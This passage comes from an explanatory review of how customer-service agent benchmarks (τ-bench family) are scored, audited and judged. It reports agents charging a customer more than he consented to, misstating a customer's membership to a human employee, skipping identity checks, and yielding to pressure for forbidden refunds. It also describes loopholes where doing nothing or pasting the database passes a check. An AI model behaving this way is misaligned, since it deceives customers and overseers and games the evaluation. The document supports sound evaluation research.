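The erratic and the predictable agent are the two extremes of this formula. Suppose each makes 8 attempts at each of 50 tasks. The erratic agent's true success rate is 75% on every task, so all its variation is within tasks, and the 95% margin shrinks to about 4 points. The predictable agent's variation is all between tasks, so its margin would remain about 12 points even after a thousand attempts per task, because every attempt at a task gives the same result as the first.

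Counting every attempt as a separate task makes a score look more precise than it is. In one of Milletarì and Kundu's simulations, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, this mistake produced a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3.

These margins apply when the score is used to estimate how well an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. Repeated attempts are enough to measure how well it does on these particular tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks were drawn at random from a larger population, but Sierra's staff wrote the retail and airline tasks by hand. If they wrote too many or too few refund requests, more attempts would not correct the mix.

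A difference between two agents is easier to detect when they are compared task by task, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. On the retail part of Thinkingbox, the Qwen model scored 64.0% before training and 67.9% afterward, each with a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to tell the two scores apart. But when Milletarì and Kundu averaged the differences on each task, the gain of 3.9 points had a standard error of only 0.8. Readers can't do this calculation from a leaderboard that publishes only one total per agent.

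Luck within tasks is also substantial, even when testers try to remove it by setting the temperature to 0, as Sierra did for τ²-bench. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested how much this helps by running coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, with no customer involved, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the normal settings. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change a word early on, after which the agent may take a different path. The airline service has a tenth as many tasks, so this kind of luck would move its score about three times as much.

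Estimating pass^k takes more attempts than estimating the average success rate. Sierra ran each τ²-bench task four times, so for k = 4 there is only one group of four attempts per task, and the task's estimate is either 0 or 1. For a single task with a true success rate of 75% per attempt, Milletarì and Kundu's formula gives the pass^4 estimate a standard error of 0.47 after four attempts and 0.29 after eight. Averaging over many tasks reduces both errors, but eight attempts still give a much more precise estimate than four.

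### Scoring without a real database

All of these scores require working records and tools, which can take longer to build than the agent. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build. To compare final states without writing such a system, Chuang and colleagues at PayPal use language models to simulate the company's tools and infer what its records would contain.

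Each task begins with a written scenario that lists the customer's goal, what the customer knows, the company's starting facts, the expected final state and the agent's expected behavior. For example, if a customer wants to add $100 to a balance and the starting facts include a valid source of funds, the expected final state is a balance $100 higher.

When the agent calls a tool, a language model writes the tool's reply, using only the scenario, the current state and the agent's request. Another model, the state tracker, then reads the episode so far and infers what the database would now contain. It records a change only if the tool's reply reported success. At the end, an LLM judge compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent completed the goal, the agent made an error or the customer made an error.

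The state tracker rereads the episode from the beginning at every step, so an error in one update does not automatically carry over to the next. Errors can still spread through the model that simulates the tools. It reads the inferred state before it replies, so a wrong balance can appear in its next message and become part of the history that the tracker reads.

Chuang and colleagues wrote 208 scenarios, kept 51 for testing and ran each of those ten times. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 85.8% of the goals, and Qwen3-30B completed 65.6%. Larger models and longer reasoning generally led to higher scores, which Chuang and colleagues take as evidence that the method ranks agents properly. It supports the ranking at most, because a judge that was equally lenient toward every agent would inflate the percentages without changing the order.

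The simulators appeared to make few mistakes. The simulated tools invented information in 1.33% of cases and the simulated customer in 0.67%. Both rates rose steadily when Chuang and colleagues deleted facts from the scenarios, so complete scenarios clearly help. The rates are far lower than the customer error rates that Sierra's human reviewers found, but those included harmless departures from the instructions, while the LLM judge in the PayPal study counted only unsupported information. The PayPal study's default customer was also an easy one that stated all its requirements at the start.

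The evidence for trusting the judges comes from 50 conversations that two human experts labeled independently. Chuang and colleagues summarize the agreement between people and judges as above 90%, but their detailed results show 82.7% for whether the agent completed the goal and 94.7% each for whether the tools and the customer invented anything. They describe these figures as the share of conversations in which both experts and the judge gave the same label. The three figures average 90.7%, but an agent's score depends on the goal-completion judgment, which had the lowest agreement.

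The 82.7% is also puzzling, because 41 of 50 conversations would be 82% and 42 would be 84%. It could be an average over the three pairs of raters, with 124 agreements in 150 comparisons. If so, all three raters agreed on fewer than 82.7% of the conversations.

With only 50 conversations, a result near 82.7% is consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 91%. Chuang and colleagues also checked 50 of the intermediate states that the tracker had inferred and found 46 (92%) correct. The Wilson interval for that result is 81% to 97%, so the tracker's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

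Raters can also agree often even if the judge is poor, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. If 86% of episodes really succeed, a judge that passes everything will agree with a perfect expert 86% of the time and detect no failures. If invented information occurs in only about 1% of conversations, a judge that never reports any will be right 99% of the time, which is better than the 94.7% agreement in the study. The raters disagreed in about 5% of cases, several times the error rates of 1.33% and 0.67% that the judge reported, so the true rates could be several times higher.

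Scores from inferred states also shifted when Chuang and colleagues used a different model as the simulator or the judge. A developer who upgrades the judge between two versions of an agent would have to rescore the older version's episodes before comparing the two versions.

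## Errors in the expected outcomes

An outcome check can be wrong even though it always gives the same verdict for the same two sets of records, because people decided what the correct records are and sometimes made mistakes. Such a mistake can make the check fail an agent that served the customer correctly, or pass one that did not.

### How a correct agent can fail

Some expected outcomes break the company's own policy. For example, the airline lets its agents compensate a customer for a delayed flight with a certificate, but only after changing or cancelling the reservation. A team at Amazon went through every airline and retail task by hand (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *SABER*). They found an airline task in which the customer wants neither a change nor a cancellation, yet the expected outcome includes a $150 certificate. An agent can pass this task only by breaking the policy.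 In a retail task, a customer asks to exchange an item for the cheapest version. The expected outcome exchanges the item for itself, although the policy requires a different version.

Other tasks have several correct results, but the check accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. One customer is told to pay with "the credit card", but the account has two cards on file. In another task, two pairs of flights both count as the second-cheapest option, but the check accepts only one.

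Faults in the records and tools can also make a task unfair. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an airline task whose expected outcome contains a different date of birth from the one the agent's tool returns. In another task, the tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price. Two tasks require cancelling reservations whose dates have already passed.

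The search for required facts in the agent's messages also causes errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode that failed even though the final records and all five expected calls were correct. The customer asked to cancel two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two other reservations remained, one for $402 and one for $306, so the agent answered $708. The episode failed because the check searched the agent's messages for "1628". That total was $920 too high because it included flights that the customer had asked to cancel, and an agent that made the same mistake would have passed.

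### The agent that does nothing

Even a correct expected outcome can be too easy to reach. In one task, the agent should refuse Sophia Taylor's cancellation request. Refusing leaves her records unchanged, so an agent that never answers her also passes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). On the airline tasks it beats an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The airline tasks include many more requests that the agent must refuse, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket. Most retail tasks require a return, an exchange or some other change to the database, so an agent that does nothing fails them.

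Refusal tasks still test whether an agent gives in to a customer and makes a forbidden change. Kirgis and colleagues found large differences in how easily customers persuaded agents to do so. But the check cannot distinguish a well-explained refusal from silence, which also makes the overall score hard to interpret. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks might have passed all 19 tasks that require no change and only 6 of the 31 that require one. Reporting the two groups separately would show this.

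Zhu and colleagues found a smaller loophole in the text search. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required facts appear verbatim in the database, so an agent could pass by pasting the entire database into a message, even though no customer would find the answer there.

### Two audits of the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 original airline tasks, using episodes from 13 models. They began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. From these they wrote criteria, which two language models applied to the episodes. People then checked every task by hand.

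| Type of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected outcome breaks the policy | 9 | The agent must cancel a flight that meets none of the conditions |
| The customer's instruction is ambiguous | 8 | The instruction does not specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is faulty | 8 | A reservation and the flight database give different dates |

The manual check was necessary because the language models flagged too many tasks. People confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged.

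Cuadron and colleagues had published their audit five months earlier, but Kirgis and colleagues discovered it only after finishing their own. Cuadron's team had flagged 24 airline tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis's team flagged. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, but would have agreed on only about 25 if each had flagged the same number at random. This is good evidence that most of the faults are real.

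The nine disagreements show that some cases are open to interpretation, and a few of the Amazon corrections are debatable. In one task, the customer claims that someone already approved a cancellation by phone. The original expected outcome left the reservation in place, but Cuadron and colleagues changed it to a cancellation because of the claimed approval. Such an approval is not one of the airline's four conditions for cancelling.

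Other corrections could not have changed a verdict. For example, the team removed unnecessary calculator calls from the lists of expected actions, but these calls don't change the records. It also let agents cancel two separate orders in either sequence, but the final state is the same both ways. A count of corrected tasks therefore overstates the number of wrong verdicts. The team estimates that faults limited retail scores to about 92% and airline scores to about 70%, which corresponds to about 15 unsolvable airline tasks rather than 24.

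The later audit was also limited because its criteria applied only to failed episodes. It could find tasks that good agents wrongly fail, but not tasks that bad agents wrongly pass. For example, the criteria would not classify a refusal task as faulty if an agent passed it by staying silent.

### How much comes from dropping hard tasks

When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half. However, removing hard tasks raises the average even when those tasks have no faults.

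Agents averaged a pass^5 of 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained, equivalent to solving 10.4 and 10.0 tasks every time. The 25 removed tasks therefore contributed only 0.4, an average pass^5 of 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks with such low scores would have nearly doubled the average, whether they were faulty or just difficult, so the evidence that these tasks were faulty is the fault identified in each one rather than the higher average.

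The 40.0% figure represents the models' capability on the whole set only if corrected versions of the faulty tasks would have been about as hard as the other tasks. The average over all 50 tasks would have stayed near 20.8% if the corrected tasks had remained just as hard as before, and would have reached 70% if every model had solved them every time.

Cuadron and colleagues provide better evidence on this question because they repaired the tasks instead of dropping them. They ran three models on the original and repaired versions and averaged the success rate over three runs.

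| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

After the repairs, GPT-5 gained the equivalent of about 17 more of the 50 airline tasks, so it must have been able to do most of the faulty ones. Qwen3 gained the equivalent of fewer than 5. Many of the repaired tasks were evidently still too hard for it, and dropping them would have made it look better than it was. The repairs also gave the simulated customers more detailed instructions, so some of the gains may have come from easier tasks rather than fairer scoring.

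The repairs also moved GPT-5 from the lowest score of the three models on the airline tasks to the highest. The original differences were small enough to be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3 on the repaired tasks. A model that follows the policy more reliably loses more points when the expected outcome violates the policy, which would also explain why more capable agents did worse on some of the faulty tasks.

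Faulty tasks can mislead a developer about whether a change to an agent helps. The main subject of the Amazon paper is a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and has the customer confirm each write. It raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks, but by only 3.1 points on the repaired ones. Cuadron and colleagues write that the gains are consistently larger on the repaired benchmark. On the airline tasks, this is true of Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3, but not of GPT-5.

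Two Princeton leaderboards show how dropping tasks changes the scores of a larger group of agents. *τ-bench (airline, original)* covers all 50 tasks and carries a warning that 24 have known faults. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the other 26. The best success rate is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the smaller one. Each leaderboard lists 13 agents, and their average success rate is 44% on the full set and 62% on the smaller one. If both list the same agents, those agents passed the 24 excluded tasks about 25% of the time.

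That is far above the pass^5 of 1.6% on the nearly identical set that Kirgis and colleagues removed. Agents could evidently pass many of the faulty tasks sometimes, but almost never five times in a row. Ambiguous instructions would produce this pattern, because the agent passes whenever the simulated customer happens to make the choice that the check accepts. A low pass^k on these tasks partly measures the simulated customer's inconsistency rather than the agent's.

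Dropping tasks also makes the score less precise. With only 26 tasks left, the 95% margin of error on a score of 83% can be as large as 14 points in each direction.

### What experts found in complete episodes

A faulty task may still produce correct verdicts in some episodes. To find out how often verdicts are wrong, Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 112 τ²-bench episodes in which Kimi K2.6 was the agent. The experts saw the messages, tool calls and record changes, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Across this and three other benchmarks, the review took about 11 minutes per episode.

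The experts disagreed with the check in 11 of the 112 episodes (9.8%). Eight were false fails and three were false passes. Given the sample size, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the agent's score was only 5 episodes, or 4.5 points, lower than the experts would have given it. However, a developer who reads the failed episodes to find out what to improve would still encounter all eight false fails.

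The 9.8% is not a reliable estimate for any one service. Vaghasiya and colleagues label the sample as retail, but their $708 example concerns flights, and one of its reservations, XEHM4B, also appears in Cuadron and colleagues' airline corrections. Either the sample contained airline tasks or the label is wrong.

The experts' standard is also debatable. They judged whether the agent achieved the customer's objective, a poor standard for requests that the policy forbids. In one of the three false passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human employee without processing the returns. The episode passed because the expected outcome was that the records would not change. The experts rejected it, but the published account does not discuss whether the policy allowed the returns. If the policy forbade them, the check may have been right. In a similar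 retail task, Cuadron and colleagues removed a return from the expected outcome because they thought an agent should not process a return before transferring the customer to a human.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also built their own checker, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, it tests conditions on the records, such as whether a calendar event now exists. It uses an LLM judge only for what these conditions can't capture, like the quality of the agent's explanation, and the judge cannot pass an episode that has failed a required condition. Across 420 episodes covering 70 tasks and six models, Tool-Veritas gave the same verdict as the experts in 401 (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed episodes that the experts had passed.

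Tool-Veritas's 95.5% agreement with the experts doesn't show that it would do better than the existing check on τ²-bench. Its developers tested it with different models on their own tasks, in areas ranging from file management to healthcare, and they don't present the result as a controlled comparison. The experts accepted 365 of the 420 episodes, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The experts agreed with Tool-Veritas every time it passed an episode, but they overturned 19 of its 74 fail verdicts, about a quarter.

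### Repairing the tasks and testing the check

Sierra included more than 75 task fixes in the March 2026 release. According to Sierra's code repository, the fixes remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, correct impossible requirements and add missing instructions for what the customer should do if a request fails. Many come from the Amazon audit, and others come from outside contributors, including Anthropic. The repository lists fixes in airline, retail and banking, while Sierra's announcement lists airline, retail and telecom.

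Audits of this kind rely on people noticing what is wrong with a task. A developer can also test a task's check by giving it results known to be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Tool-Veritas, tested the checks for 146 airline and banking tasks this way. Its main purpose is to have language models write checks for tasks that lack them, which requires trustworthy existing checks for comparison.

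For each task, Zhang and colleagues automatically altered the expected actions by leaving out a step or changing a detail to a neighboring value, which made the result almost correct. They also tried doing nothing. A sound check should reject all of these. They then added harmless steps, such as an extra lookup, which a sound check should accept.

In 89 of the 146 tasks, the check was right every time. In another 33, it rejected the agent that did nothing but accepted at least one almost correct result. On average, it rejected only 53% of the almost correct results in these tasks. One possible reason is that some steps leave no trace in the final records, so comparing records can't show whether an agent skipped them. No check rejected a correct result because of a harmless extra step.

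The remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline set, expect no change to the records. In 23 of them, an agent that does nothing receives full marks. The banking tasks first appeared in the March 2026 release, so this problem remains after the repairs. It may have grown, since 23 tasks are close to half of the airline set, compared with the 38% that Zhu and colleagues found. Some correct repairs could have contributed. For example, removing the unjustified $150 certificate from an expected outcome creates another task that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

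One way to solve this is used in a banking task, where the agent has to record that it verified the customer's identity. The check rejects an otherwise identical episode without that record. If the airline's agents had to log each refusal and its reason, the expected outcome of Taylor's task would no longer be empty, and a silent agent would fail the task.

Testing with altered results cannot replace an audit, because it relies on the original expected actions being correct. In the task with the unjustified certificate, an episode without the certificate would count as wrong, and a check that rejected it would pass the test. Someone who compared the expected outcome with the policy would find that error, but might not notice that a check is too lenient.

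### Which older scores remain comparable

Scores are directly comparable only if the agents faced the same customer instructions and expected outcomes. Airline scores from before the March 2026 repairs therefore shouldn't be ranked with later ones. GPT-5's score rose from 45% to 79% on the Amazon version without any change to the model. The cleaned versions are not interchangeable either, because Amazon repaired the faulty tasks, Princeton dropped them, and Sierra made its own fixes.

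Older airline scores are somewhat more useful for comparing agents with each other, since every agent faced the same faults. This applies to τ-bench and mostly to τ²-bench, which kept the faulty airline and retail tasks, according to Cuadron and colleagues. But the faults do not lower every agent's score equally, so a small lead on the old tasks is weak evidence that one agent is better.

Retail scores changed less, by 3 to 9 points for the three models in the Amazon experiment. A 5-point gap between an old and a new retail score could therefore come from the fixes alone, but a 20-point gap probably reflects a real difference. Telecom scores are probably the least affected, because a program generated and verified those tasks. However, Sierra's two descriptions differ on whether the fixes included telecom, so telecom comparisons also need the version number. Banking has no scores from before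 the release.

The name of a task set does not fully identify its version. Sierra's recommended default set, "base", matches the structure of the original τ-bench, but the corrected tasks have different instructions or expected outcomes. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, treats τ²-bench and τ³-bench as separate benchmarks, and users cannot install both in the same environment.

If a correction to a task changes only the expected outcome, a developer can rescore saved episodes without running the agent again. If it changes the customer's instruction, the conversation might have gone differently, so the developer has to run the task again.

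## Correct records reached by breaking the rules

Repairing faulty expected outcomes makes the outcome check fairer, but the check still covers only the final records and the required facts. Breaking the policy along the way makes an agent fail only if it changes the final records or causes the agent to leave out a required fact. Some users of the benchmark believe otherwise; *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), for example, incorrectly states that a τ-bench agent that violates any rule receives no reward. The tools don't always prevent violations either, since some of them carry out forbidden calls, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) notes.

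### A $209 charge for a $69 upgrade

In one airline task, a customer named Omar Rossi wants to change a one-way booking from Newark to Chicago. He asks to move from basic economy to economy, change the passenger from Ivan Garcia to himself, and have three checked bags. The expected outcome includes all three changes, with any charges going to his gift card.

Cao and colleagues describe an episode in which Mistral-Large-3 handled Rossi's request without looking up the economy fares. It told him that he had paid $131, estimated the new price at $200, and asked him to approve the $69 difference, which he did. The agent then changed the cabin, and the system charged his gift card the real difference, $209. The policy requires the customer's explicit consent to such a charge, but Rossi had approved only $69. The episode passed because the final records were correct and the task lists no facts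 that the agent must state.

The agent's next message gave the $209 charge and the remaining balance, and the simulated customer, Rossi, then moved on to his bags, although Cao and colleagues write that he left believing he had paid only $69. They also say that the agent invented the $131, citing the $161 payment shown in the booking, but $131 is the new $340 fare minus the $209 charge. Neither point changes the fact that consent was missing.

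An episode can also pass when the agent makes a false statement. A customer named Mei Brown falsely claimed to be a Gold member, and GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member. But when it transferred her to a human employee, it called her a Gold member in its summary and asked for an exception. The episode passed because the records hadn't changed, but an employee who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

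Skipped identity checks are just as hard to see in the records, because if the customer is genuine, the records are the same with or without the check. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found seven cases in which the agent o4-mini made account changes without verifying the customer's identity. Missing consent appears to be common. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests an automatic guard for tool calls, counted 338 writes that the customer had not confirmed, across passing and failing episodes combined.

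### Six more conditions for success

Cao and colleagues propose grading an agent on four axes. Utility is the benchmark's own pass rate. Efficiency covers time, tokens, turns and unnecessary tool calls. Interaction quality is how well the agent serves and informs the customer. Procedural integrity is whether the agent's actions and statements agree with the policy and the data. They also require a passing episode to meet six conditions drawn from the last two axes, and they call a pass that fails any of them a "corrupt success".

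| Condition | What the agent must do | Breach in a passing episode |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Act within the policy | Offers a $100 certificate to an ineligible customer |
| Policy faithfulness | Describe the policy correctly | Says Gold members get one free bag instead of three or four |
| Execution consistency | Match its actions to its words | Agrees to a transfer but never makes it |
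| Data faithfulness | Report the data correctly | Gives an 11 p.m. departure as 5 p.m. |
| Intent adherence | Respect the customer's wishes | Charges Rossi $209 after he agreed to $69 |
| Question fulfillment | Answer direct questions or explain why not | Transfers a customer without answering a question |

The benchmark's result is multiplied by a score of 1 or 0 for each condition, so a single breach turns a pass into a fail. Cao and colleagues also graded tone, use of the right account and protection of personal data, but left these out of the formula because all three agents had perfect scores on them.

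The agents were GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Between 27% and 78% of their passes failed at least one condition.

| Agent | Retail: passed | Retail: also met all six | Airline: passed | Airline: also met all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 passed more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking but met all the conditions less often. GPT-5's pass^4 in retail fell from 58% to 24% when it also had to meet all the conditions, and 24% was the highest score of any agent in either service.

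GPT-5 was also the judge that detected the breaches. It received the policy, the expected outcome and the whole episode, and had to identify the turn where each breach occurred. People checked a random sample of 150 of its findings and confirmed 134 (89%). They also reviewed all 131 passing airline episodes it had flagged and confirmed 124 (95%). Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's own share of corrupt successes in airline only from 27% to 25%.

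These checks show that most of the reported breaches are real. But people reviewed only what the judge had flagged, so the checks don't measure how many breaches it missed, and the true shares could be higher. The comparison between agents is less certain because GPT-5 graded its own episodes. If it tends to overlook its own kinds of mistakes, part of its lead comes from the grading. In four of the Mistral episodes, the breach was not the agent's fault, because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an action it had promised.

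### Right by luck

An agent can also skip a required lookup and reach the right result because the customer happened to tell the truth. Suppose the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a flight she says she booked this morning. If the agent cancels it without checking the booking date, the records are correct only because she told the truth. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near miss.

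The method for finding near misses uses a tool that turns the written policy into short programs, one for each rule about a write. Each program retrieves the facts it needs, such as the booking date, and checks whether the policy allows the write. After an episode, the method replays these programs for every write the agent made. Whenever a program would look something up, the method searches the agent's earlier tool calls for the same information. If the agent never retrieved it, the write is a near miss.

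Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of the 50 airline tasks in Amazon's corrected version. Near misses with a correct final state occurred in 8% to 17% of the episodes that contained a write. These percentages are shares of episodes, although *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites them as shares of state-changing calls.

Near misses must make up a larger share of passing episodes with a write than of all episodes with a write, because the latter include failures. Qwen2.5-72B made writes in 144 of its 200 episodes but passed only about 78. Its roughly 12 near misses are 8% of the episodes with a write, but at least 15% of those that passed.

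One of the researchers labeled about 400 episodes by hand, and the method agreed with every label. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about 28 of the episodes were near misses and the team had used the same episodes to choose this version from four. A version that used another model to write the search code raised more false alarms than correct ones. The lookup that agents skipped most often, checking a flight's status, also relied on a tool that the team had added to the benchmark.

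Other studies of passing episodes report rule-breaking rates from 1% to 83%. The rates vary largely because the studies count different things. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual writes in retail episodes and finds that 35% to 47% of those writes had missing lookups, even though guards were checking the agent's calls. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) counts only breaches of rules that a program can test. It finds few in passing airline episodes, because a forbidden write usually also makes the episode fail.

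| Source | What counts as a breach | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Any rule in the agent's instructions | 83% of passing episodes (48 of 58, one model) |
| Cao and colleagues | Any of the six conditions | 27–78% of passing episodes |
| *PolicyGuide* | A missing lookup before a write | 35–47% of writes in passing retail episodes |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | A missing lookup before a write | 8–17% of airline episodes with a write |
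| *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | A rule that a program can test | 1%, 5% and 17% of passing airline episodes in three sets |

The problem also occurs outside the τ-bench family, the source of all the figures above. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in regulated services such as banking and insurance. In one task, a customer reports an unauthorized payment by phone. If the bank wants the report confirmed in writing, US law requires it to say so and to give the address. The filed dispute can be identical whether or not the agent tells the customer this. Across 840 episodes, the models reached the right outcome in 69%, but reached it with every required step in only 14%. Any failed requirement, however minor, counts against an episode, and Yu and colleagues stress that a failure is not a legal finding.

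Newer models do better but still break rules. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act as advocates for patients, agents broke at least one rule in 254 of the 921 episodes with a correct outcome (28%). Claude Opus 5 reached the correct outcome most often, in 82% of its episodes, but it broke a rule in 36% of those correct episodes, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents broke rules more often on harder tasks, from 11% of correct episodes in the easiest group to 45% in the hardest.

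### Giving in to a persistent customer

An agent that grants a forbidden refund or upgrade usually fails the outcome check, because this changes the records. But the average score doesn't show why it failed.

Kirgis and colleagues used 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. An LLM judge counted the agent as giving in only if a clear rule forbade the request, the customer had pushed for it, and the agent then granted it or promised to. Mistakes unrelated to the pressure, such as changing the wrong reservation, did not count.

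GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. One possible reason is that an agent fails a task under pass^5 whether it gives in on one of five attempts or on all five. An agent can also fail tasks in less harmful ways, such as not making a change that the policy allows. A company that saw only the scores would not know which model was more likely to give improper refunds.

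Kirgis and colleagues expect easily persuaded agents to do much worse in real use, where they think such pressure is more common. It may not be, because the 13 tasks already make up more than half of the 25 they considered sound. But customers who discover that an agent gives in may well press it more often.

A separate score for rule-breaking would show such differences. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists compliance beside accuracy, and the two scores rank agents differently. One agent solves 72% of the tasks with a compliance score of 0.86, while another solves 59% with a compliance score of 0.92.

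### Does the route matter if the result is right?

Some would argue that customers and companies care about results, so an agent that reaches the right one by an unexpected route has done its job. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that code-based graders can be "brittle to valid variations". It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. That task was graded on its outcome, and grading every step would leave even less room for good solutions that the test's designers didn't expect.

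Sharma and colleagues found 723 rule breaches in episodes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 449 of them the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The agent also broke a rule when it added $248 and $259 without using the calculator tool, although its total of $507 was correct. Few companies would reject an agent for either breach, so the 83% figure is a poor measure of how often customers were at risk.

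Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict an agent's later behavior, and a success that depended on luck may not be repeated. This is a good answer for skipped lookups, which work only when customers are honest. In other cases the objection doesn't apply, because the breach is itself a bad result for someone. Rossi paid $140 more than he had agreed to, and the outcome check missed it only because the expected outcome doesn't include what he agreed to. Anthropic also accepts that some steps matter, and its sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity even if the refund is correct.

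The disagreement is therefore mostly about which rules to enforce. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies separate binding rules from advice when they write the policy. One way to decide whether a rule should be binding is to consider what could happen if an agent broke it under less favorable circumstances. Skipping an identity check could let a stranger cancel someone's flight, whereas sending a message together with a tool call would still do no harm.

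A tester may be able to catch skipped lookups without process rules by adding a second version of the task, in which the customer still claims to have booked this morning but actually booked last week. An agent that doesn't check the date will wrongly cancel the flight and fail the ordinary outcome check.

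## LLM judges compared with human experts

Testing an agent on two versions of a task works only if someone has defined the correct result of each version in advance. Nobody does this for live conversations, so when a real traveler asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight, there is no expected outcome to compare the records with. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) lists what companies use instead: satisfaction surveys, the share of requests handled without a human employee, and LLM judges. Of these, only LLM judges examine what the agent did. The other two measures can look good even when the agent is wrong, because a customer who received a forbidden refund is probably satisfied and the request counts as handled.

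### What the judge sees

Im describes a τ²-bench episode in which a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The policy forbids it, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway and the conversation ends politely.

An LLM judge given only the conversation can tell that a customer asked to cancel a reservation and apparently succeeded. If it also has the tool calls, it can confirm the cancellation, and it may find the fare and booking date in the agent's lookups. It needs the policy to determine that these facts rule out a cancellation. If it has the expected outcome, it doesn't have to interpret the policy, because it can check directly that a reservation that should still exist is gone.

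A judge can receive the expected outcome as a list of written statements. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) convert each task's required tool calls and answers into short notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". For each note, the judge decides several times whether the agent fulfilled it, and the majority verdict counts. The tester does not have to write a program that inspects the database, but somebody still has to know the right result, so the method suits tests better than live conversations.

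### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of episodes on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. If 90 of 100 episodes are true successes and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with a perfect expert 90% of the time but misses all 10 failures.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

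Chance agreement is how often the judge and the expert would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Here the judge passes 100% and the expert 90%, so they would agree on 90% by chance. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), or 0. A judge that always matched the expert would have a kappa of 1.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tests assistants that work with images, and it uses one judge for the assistant and another for the simulated user. A person checked 100 episodes and found the simulated user's behavior acceptable in 90. The user judge gave the same verdict in 77 episodes, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. It identified 4 of the 10 bad episodes, and it would have agreed with the person in 90 episodes if it had passed them all.

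Kappa can also be misleading, because it can fall even when raters agree more often. In Im's study, two people labeled whether agents had complied with the policy. They agreed on 65% of the episodes at first and on 74% after discussing the criteria, but their kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31. Both now labeled more episodes compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

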